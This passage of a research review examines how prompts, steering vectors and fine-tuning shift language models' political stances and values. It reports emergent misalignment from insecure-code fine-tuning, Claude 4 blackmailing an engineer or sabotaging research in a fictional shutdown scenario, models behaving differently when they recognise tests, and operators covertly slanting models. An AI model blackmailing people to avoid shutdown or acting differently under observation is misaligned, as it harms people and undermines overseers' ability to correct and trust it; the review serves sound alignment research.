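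Experiments support most of the predictions that follow from how the methods work, except that vectors fade even though the software adds them afresh at every token. A prompt should stop acting once someone deletes it, lose influence as the conversation grows, and compete with what the user writes, because both are text. A vector should also stop acting once it is removed. Fine-tuned weights should hold up in long conversations and arguments and be vulnerable mainly to later training, which could also change how the model responds to an old prompt or vector.

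### Removing a prompt or vector

Deleting a persona prompt brings back the model's usual answers in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the earlier replies stay in the context, and the model may go on playing the role they suggest. This effect can be strong even when the model didn't write those replies. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a prewritten conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

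Simply reading political text can also shift a model's answers, though the effect is milder. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models 51 political survey questions before and after the models read long texts from the opposing side. Grok 4 switched sides in 27% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 18% and GPT-5 in 14%. Some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs, but replies that remain in the conversation after a persona is deleted could plausibly preserve part of a political shift.

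The effect of a steering vector can also remain in the software's memory after someone switches the vector off, because the software saves computation by storing some of the values it computed for earlier tokens. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, compared steered conversations that reused these stored values with ones that didn't, and found no reliable difference in how fast the effect faded. But they kept steering the new replies in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show what remains after steering stops.

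None of these studies directly tested whether a political shift outlasts the prompt that caused it. A direct test would be to have a model write several replies as a conservative, then delete the persona prompt and ask the model about an issue it hadn't yet discussed. Deleting the prompt changes little in a fine-tuned model, and only removing the adapter or restoring the old weights reliably undoes the shift.

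### Drift over a long conversation

Researchers call the gradual loss of a prompt's effect instruction drift. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B Chat talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction always to reply in French. For each round, they asked one copy a test question and scored its answer with a short program. Over eight rounds, the copy followed its own prompt less and less and began to follow its partner's, although it had seen only the partner's messages. A model with a conservative persona might similarly drift towards talking like a progressive user, even if the user never argues.

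Li and colleagues suspect that the model pays less attention to the prompt as the conversation grows. They measured the prompt's share of attention,

$$\pi = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{prompt}} \alpha_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share that goes to token $i$, and the shares of all tokens so far add up to 1. If the model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In Llama 2 7B, the share instead stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. That alone doesn't prove that lost attention causes the drift, but artificially raising the prompt's share made the model follow it more reliably.

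Newer models still drift from an assigned persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 played a student with ADHD over 14 replies. Repeating the full persona during the conversation cut the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22–27%. The most effective method cut it by 87%, using a second model that compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a specific correction. No method stopped the drift completely. An operator with a political persona could try the same correction, replacing the study's ADHD questionnaire with a judge of political stance.

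Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested whether a vector lasts longer than a prompt. They gave two small models occupational roles, such as a lawyer or a cashier, and held 18 conversations of 30 turns for each method. A judge scored how well each reply fitted the role, from 0 to 3:

| Model | Method | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
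| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the vector's effect faded at a rate that wasn't reliably different from the prompt's. Combining the two produced a larger initial shift, but the advantage was gone by the end. On Llama, the vector's effect faded more slowly, probably because it was smaller to begin with.

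Other steering methods have done somewhat better. *DIAL* (2026) steers every token with a method trained to imitate instructions. Over ten turns, it preserved a concept better than a prompt given once at the start, but its effect still weakened. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, removed traces of topic and style from their vectors. Their method kept a combined score of 80% for concept and fluency over 20 turns, while other steering methods drifted. By the end, it was about level with a system prompt. All these results concern roles, concepts or styles, and it is unknown how fast the effect of a political vector fades.

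### When the same push has a different effect

A vector of constant size can lose its effect because the conversation changes how the model responds to it. Lampinen and colleagues looked for this in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear probe on general yes-or-no questions to find a direction that separates true answers from false ones, then applied it to questions about the topic of a conversation. The margin is

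$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. The margin is positive when the true answers score higher overall. In the conversation about chakras, it became negative for questions on that topic but stayed positive for general ones. In a scripted argument between two AIs over whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that the model was playing a role and hadn't changed what it knew.

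They then steered the model along a related direction, computed just before each answer, that normally makes it say "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, this made it say "yes" less often, but after a conversation about consciousness, the steering had its usual effect.

Researchers usually compute a political vector from short texts with no conversation before them, so the vector could fail in the same way. In an invented example, adding a conservative vector raises the probability of a conservative answer from 50% to 88% at the start of a conversation but lowers it from 50% to 27% after a long role-play. An operator who responded by increasing the steering strength would lower the probability further.

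Lampinen and colleagues didn't test political directions, but there is some reason to expect them to change too. Kozlowski and colleagues found that a conservative persona reversed which end of the liberal–conservative axis Llama associated with "good". However, only a few, rather extreme conversations reversed the factuality scores. Stories that were clearly fiction changed the scores much less, and Gemma 3 4B showed little change in any conversation. Political steering experiments have used only small models, so they may have missed a problem that grows with model size. A developer should test a vector both at the start and late in long conversations.

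### Political personas in debate

Political personas drift too, at least in debates. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), models prompted to argue as Republicans or Democrats moved towards the underlying model's own leaning. After fine-tuning changed that leaning, the prompted debaters moved towards the new one. This is the most direct political evidence that a fine-tuned position outlasts a prompted one.

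*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) reports ten-round debates between a simulated Republican, Democrat and neutral American, using five models including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. A judge model rated each speaker's position from 1 to 7. The Republicans moved towards the Democrats, who mostly kept their positions. The neutral speaker usually sided with the Democrat, so the Republican often faced two opponents, which may partly explain why the Republicans moved more.

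When the researchers announced that a closing statement was due, the Republicans moved further. The study measures this with a ratio:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{middle}} - A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{middle}} - A_{\text{first}}}$$

where the $A$ terms are a speaker's average position in the middle rounds and its positions at the end and the start. A negative value means the speaker ended up further from its opening position. The Republican average was −2.18 with the announcement and −0.03 without it. The first figure sounds dramatic, but a move from 2.8 at the start to 3.0 in the middle and 3.4 at the end would already give −2.

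A debate combines a long conversation with opposing arguments, and either could shift a model's attitudes. Debates between speakers from the same party help to separate the two effects, but the results conflict. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, speakers became more moderate when debating their own side, which suggests that a persona fades even without opposition. Bandaru and colleagues found that such speakers sometimes became more extreme. The two studies used different models, and the earlier one had speakers rate their own attitudes. Either difference could explain the conflict. The debate format may also add to the drift, since *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work in which instructions to debate made personas less stable. A cleaner test would keep the persona fixed and vary the user's identity and opinion separately, as *How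 Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) does.

### A user who keeps arguing

Even without a political intervention, models become more likely to accept a user's arguments as the user persists. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue about Political Compass propositions with four Qwen and Llama models for five turns. Between the first turn and the fifth, the share of replies that accepted the user's argument rose from 7% to 27% for conservative positions and from 40% to 68% for progressive ones. A model can accept an argument without changing sides, so these figures overstate the change in stance. Arguments from real online debates were less effective, and 63% of the models' final replies still challenged them. The simulated users were told to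 keep pressing, whereas the real people had been writing to each other.

Fine-tuning changed which users the models gave way to in an argument. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 8B on articles about the same 52,304 topics from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Grok's developer. The Wikipedia copy was 13 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one, while the Grokipedia copy was about 1 point more likely to accept one from a right-wing user. For Qwen3 32B, the gap fell from 9 points to almost zero. The researchers didn't test whether a model deliberately trained to be right-wing keeps its positions against a left-wing user.

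A fine-tuned shift would probably withstand argument better than a prompted one, as fine-tuned false facts did in experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Prompted shifts can also withstand some argument. Kabir found that a political persona outweighed arguments shown alongside it. But persistent argument can move even a strong model. On moral dilemmas and safety questions, Geng and colleagues found that after ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%.

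The durability of political steering has been tested only against a contrary instruction in a single prompt. Zhang's steering vectors overrode an instruction to rewrite text neutrally, but often failed to override an instruction to vote as a liberal or a conservative. It is unknown whether a steered model holds its position through several turns of political argument.

### Training the model again

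Later training can quickly undo fine-tuning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher for positivity at first, but their scores fell faster after a few negative examples and ended up lower. The pattern was the same for safe and unsafe answers, and it was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

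Ji and colleagues compare a model to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest one stretches least. In their theory, later training changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta D_1 = |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta D_2$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta D$ is how far the model's output moves away from it. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the model moves 1,000 times as far from the fine-tuning data as from the pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual examples and argues that the ones that conflict most with the model's current answers push it back most strongly toward its pretrained behavior.

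Ji and colleagues also found that training a model back towards an earlier stage gave a lower loss than training it forwards. This is weaker evidence than the film reviews, because the loss also depends on how predictable the training text is, and the earlier model may have written more predictable answers.

The theory doesn't clearly predict which political position a model would return to, because pretraining text contains both left-wing and right-wing opinions. There is evidence that a developer's original political settings don't last, because every political fine-tune of a chat model trains over them, and some needed only a few hundred examples. A shift that a second developer adds may be just as easy to reverse.

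None of these studies shifted a model's politics through training and then trained it on something else. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* found that a political shift can survive general data mixed into the same training run, but general data that comes afterwards may have a different effect. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model to be left-wing and another to be right-wing, train both on the same mathematics problems, and measure how much of the political gap between them remained.

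Prompts and vectors can also stop working as intended after a model update. The prompted debaters in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* shifted towards the political leaning that the new training had given the model. The political features in *The Neutral Mask* had much less effect on instruct Llama than on base Llama, though a difference in format may partly explain this. An operator should therefore repeat the political tests after every update.

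The table shows what kind of evidence exists for each method and test:

| Test | System prompt | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | **Inferred from other behaviour:** the shift ends in a new conversation, but earlier replies may prolong it in the same one | **Inferred from other behaviour:** same as for a prompt; the effect of stored values is unknown | **Measured on politics:** the shift remains with no ideology in the prompt |
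| Long conversation | **Measured on politics:** personas drift in debates, usually towards the model's own leaning | **Inferred from other behaviour:** the effect fades, often about as fast as a prompt's | **Measured on politics:** prompted debaters drift towards the fine-tuned leaning |
| Contrary pressure | **Measured on politics:** Republican personas give ground over ten rounds | **Measured on politics** for one contrary instruction, with mixed results; **unknown** for sustained argument | **Measured on politics** for which users the model gives way to; **inferred from other behaviour** for keeping its own position |
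| Later training | **Measured on politics:** the same personas drift towards the model's new leaning | **Measured on politics:** the same features had much less effect after instruction training, in one model | **Inferred from other behaviour:** a little opposing data can reverse the shift |

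## From political stances to values in general

Experiments on politics suggest that a language model's values in general are easy to shift but hard to shift precisely. Research on honesty and harmful behaviour supports the claim that they are easy to shift, at least for fine-tuning. But training often changes either more or less than the developer wanted.

A model's values, in this sense, are whatever its answers and actions consistently favour, such as honesty over flattery. The argument from politics runs like this:

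1. Political answers are a fair sample of a model's values.
2. System prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering all move political answers.
3. The movement spreads to things that nobody targeted.
4. So a model's values in general are easy to shift and hard to shift cleanly.

There is strong evidence that a model's political answers can be shifted, despite exceptions such as Llama 3.1 8B's refusals to play a conservative. The finding that changing one attitude or behaviour can change others is also well supported. Training GPT-4.1 on economics alone shifted its answers on crime, and steering one behaviour in small models changed many others. It is much less certain that political attitudes are representative of values in general.

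### Opinions that come in packages

Politics may be a special case because training text is full of people who name their party and hold the opinions that usually go with it. Honesty and kindness aren't tied to parties in this way, so they might not shift together as political opinions do.

The best reply is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects other than programming. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing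 Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts.

The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the wider change must have come from what the examples implied about their author. Someone who adds security holes to a program without disclosing them is probably careless or malicious, unlike a teacher who writes them for a course. The 2026 study found a set of directions in the model's activations that existed before fine-tuning and carried the broad misalignment. Keeping the activations out of those directions during training prevented the misalignment, and adding the directions to the original model produced it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) similarly traces emergent misalignment to a "misaligned persona" feature.

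Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) turned this idea into a tool in *Persona Vectors*. They computed vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up by comparing a model's activations under opposing system prompts. When fine-tuning made two small open models show more of a trait, their activations had usually also moved along that trait's vector. The researchers could limit the change by adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training didn't have to change the weights as much to produce it. The political fine-tuning studies didn't try this, although it could be a more direct way to limit spillover than freezing neurons.

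So values outside politics also change together, but only loosely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training partly predict how badly it will answer afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models on eight kinds of bad behaviour and finds that models with almost the same overall rate can differ substantially in which kinds they show.

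An attempt to repair a model also shows that its values are only loosely linked, because restoring its honesty did not fully restore the others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 41% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. Two methods of steering the model back towards honesty raised that score to 75–79%, well above where it had started, but 21–24% of answers were still misaligned.

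Politics is also a small part of what people use models for. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues in a sample of 250,000 conversations described in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Everyday advice involves other values. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) reduces the thousands of values that Claude expresses to four axes, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. The small number of axes needed to capture the main patterns suggests that values vary together outside politics as well. But some of this may come from the conversations, since grieving users and users debugging code call for different groups of values.

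### Trained to take no side

A second reason to treat politics as special is that developers mostly train chat models to avoid taking a political position. A persona prompt then supplies a position where the developer chose not to, which may be much easier than overturning a value the developer wanted the model to hold.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms, and be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would recognise. Anthropic puts these instructions in the system prompt of its consumer app. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit written character traits, one of which is that a reader should be unable to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal.

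To measure the result, Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as a request to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and another to argue for Republican healthcare policy. Another model checks whether the two replies are equally detailed, helpful and well supported. It also records refusals and whether each reply acknowledges the other side. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of them, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%.

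By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The outlet, which is largely automated, tested the two smaller models on its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge model from another company rated both as even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. These results are encouraging but can't confirm the 99% score, because a model with a true rate of 92% would still pass all 36 pairs about one time in twenty.

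*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) tests whether a model is objective by default. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that GPT-5 was less biased on this test than any earlier OpenAI model.

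Both evaluations measure how a model treats political views, not where it falls on a left–right axis. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still choose the left-wing option whenever a questionnaire forced a choice. This helps explain how Anthropic's models can score so well on even-handedness while Claude Opus 4.8 often gave The Washington Post only left-leaning arguments. The Post asked the model what to do about an issue, while Anthropic mostly asks for help with one side or the other.

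The neutrality objection is strong against evidence from prompts. Anthropic explicitly lets developers who use its API configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. When Claude answers as a Marxist because an operator told it to, it is following Anthropic's rules, which is little evidence about whether a prompt could also make it help with a poisoning. The objection is much weaker against evidence from fine-tuning. Betley's model had learned not to recommend crimes, and fine-tuning it on examples of insecure code was enough to weaken that.

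### Values or role-play?

A model that answers as a Marxist may be playing a part, in which case persona experiments measure the range of parts it can play. Fine-tuning partly avoids this objection because the new position appears without a persona in the prompt, though fine-tuning could just make the model play one part all the time.

A better reply is that the ordinary assistant may also be a role the model plays. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. Those models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think,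 and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

If developers' training attaches good values partly to a character, role-play isn't a separate, harmless category, because a model could act badly simply when a situation no longer cues that character. Blackmail does the same damage whether or not the model is role-playing. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that their tests failed to cue the character, since the model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to continue it as science fiction might.

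The distinction still helps predict how a model will behave later. A prompted role tends to fade in long conversations, while fine-tuned beliefs usually persist when challenged. A developer can test whether a value is more than a performance by checking whether it holds under pressure and in tasks that don't mention it.

### Does safety training hold better?

Developers put more effort into preventing dangerous behaviour than into shaping political answers, so safety values may be harder to shift. Evidence from Claude 4 suggests that these values hold best in situations that resemble the training. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats. When researchers gave the model tools and a goal, and placed it in a fictional company that planned to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the chats hadn't covered this kind of situation.

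They then tried several ways to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime:

| Added training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics (29 million tokens) | 3% |
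| The same with more data (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite of the replies | 19% |

In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it, so this data was less like the tests than any of the other data. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data on dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

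In the final rewrite, Claude revised each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. The last row shows that without this step, the advice data was no better than simple examples of good behaviour. The quality of the reasoning in the replies seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of situation.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in another experiment. These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model more harmless. The result therefore doesn't show whether the new values would survive training in the opposite direction, and emergent misalignment suggests they might not.

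### How a change can be too broad and too narrow

It is unclear why training on a few hundred answers about economics can change a model's views on crime, and training on insecure code can make it praise dictators, when training on 30 million tokens of good behaviour barely improved Claude's behaviour in very similar situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment as one reason that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work.

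One explanation is that training spreads as far as the examples reveal something about the character behind them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes in a careful voice 90% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. Let $g$ be the chance that the careful voice would write a given training example and $c$ the chance that the careless voice would. If the model treats the example as evidence about which voice to use, the careless voice's new share is

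$$\frac{0.1\,c}{0.1\,c + 0.9\,g}$$

| Training example | Careful voice would write it ($g$) | Careless voice would write it ($c$) | New share of careless voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code with no explanation | 1% | 50% | 85% |
| Insecure code for a security course | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Declining to blackmail, with no reason | 95% | 80% | 9% |
| Declining to blackmail, with ethical reasons | 60% | 5% | 1% |

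Careful and careless writers would both usually decline to blackmail someone, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of character. A good explanation of the ethics is stronger evidence, because few careless writers would give one. This difference would also fit the contrast between answers about musical taste, which shifted GPT-4.1's politics, and bare names of sports teams, which produced no partisan shift in Qwen.

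In real training, a model can learn a narrow rule, such as always refusing in scenarios of this kind. Once that rule fits the examples, training has little left to correct, and the rest of the model's behaviour stays as it was. So 10,000 bare refusals don't add up to overwhelming evidence, as they would if training applied this formula to one example after another.

Researchers also use different standards in the two kinds of study. They count harm as spreading even if it appears in only some situations, but expect a repair to work in nearly all of them. When a well-behaved model starts to give misaligned answers to 6% of unrelated questions, they call the effect broad because the rate should be close to zero. When training lowers misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, they call the effect minor, though the change is slightly larger in percentage points.

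Studies of spillover and of repair also test different kinds of generalization. Political experiments usually test whether a shift on one topic spreads to others within the same chat or questionnaire format. The failures in Claude 4 appeared when the model went from conversation to taking actions. An attitude could spread easily across topics and still not carry over to a new kind of task.

Some evidence suggests that developers can get the breadth they want when they can measure the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The best methods reduced each failure, also worked on tests the agents hadn't used, and largely preserved general ability. This counts against the claim that values are always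 hard to shift cleanly. But a model can keep its general ability while its other values change, and the agents worked on failures that already had good benchmarks.

Even a good benchmark covers only some situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that recognise when they are in a test. Surprisingly, models that often reasoned about the test obeyed warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases. A developer who measures a value only in tests may therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

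### A service or a lever

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) argues that steerable values can help one AI system serve people who disagree with one another. A model could set out the range of reasonable answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did for The Washington Post. It could take a particular perspective on request, as with a persona prompt. Or its answers could vary in the same proportions as a population's, which Jo aimed to achieve by training on survey data.

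Anthropic's policy is to offer a range of answers in its own app, where it aims for even-handedness, and to let API customers request perspectives that reflect other values. Letting customers do this seems reasonable for a religious school that wants a tutor to reflect its beliefs, provided the families know about it.

Whoever writes the system prompt or trains the weights can use the same control to influence a model's answers. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 leaned left on many issues but gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Elon Musk's public position. The Decoder sees this as a sign of deliberate intervention. That is plausible given the earlier changes to Grok's system prompt, but one matching issue doesn't prove it. According to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, a third of Grok's answers contained only right-leaning arguments, so this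 wasn't the only one.

Models don't always have the politics their owners want. The social media platform Gab says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, yet in the same test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Governments can also put pressure on developers. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI".

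A shift in a model's political attitudes probably matters most where users know least. Only about 0.01% of US conversations in Anthropic's September sample asked Claude whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often have few other sources on these, so they would find it harder to notice a slant.

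Whether steering serves users or gives someone else influence over them depends largely on whether they chose it and can undo it. Users can delete a persona prompt they wrote, but they usually can't see an operator's prompt, and fine-tuning leaves no text to find. The laboratories' published scores offer little protection against hidden steering. Anthropic, for example, ran its 2025 evaluation with the system prompt from its own app, so the results don't carry over to a product where another company has written the prompt.

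Imprecise control is also a bigger problem for someone who wants a model to represent particular views than for someone who wants to use it to persuade people. A model meant to represent a left-wing traditionalist has to get both the left-wing and the traditionalist views right, and the models that Bućan and colleagues tested did worst on such combinations. A propagandist who wants to move readers to the right on taxes may not mind if the model's answers on crime move too.
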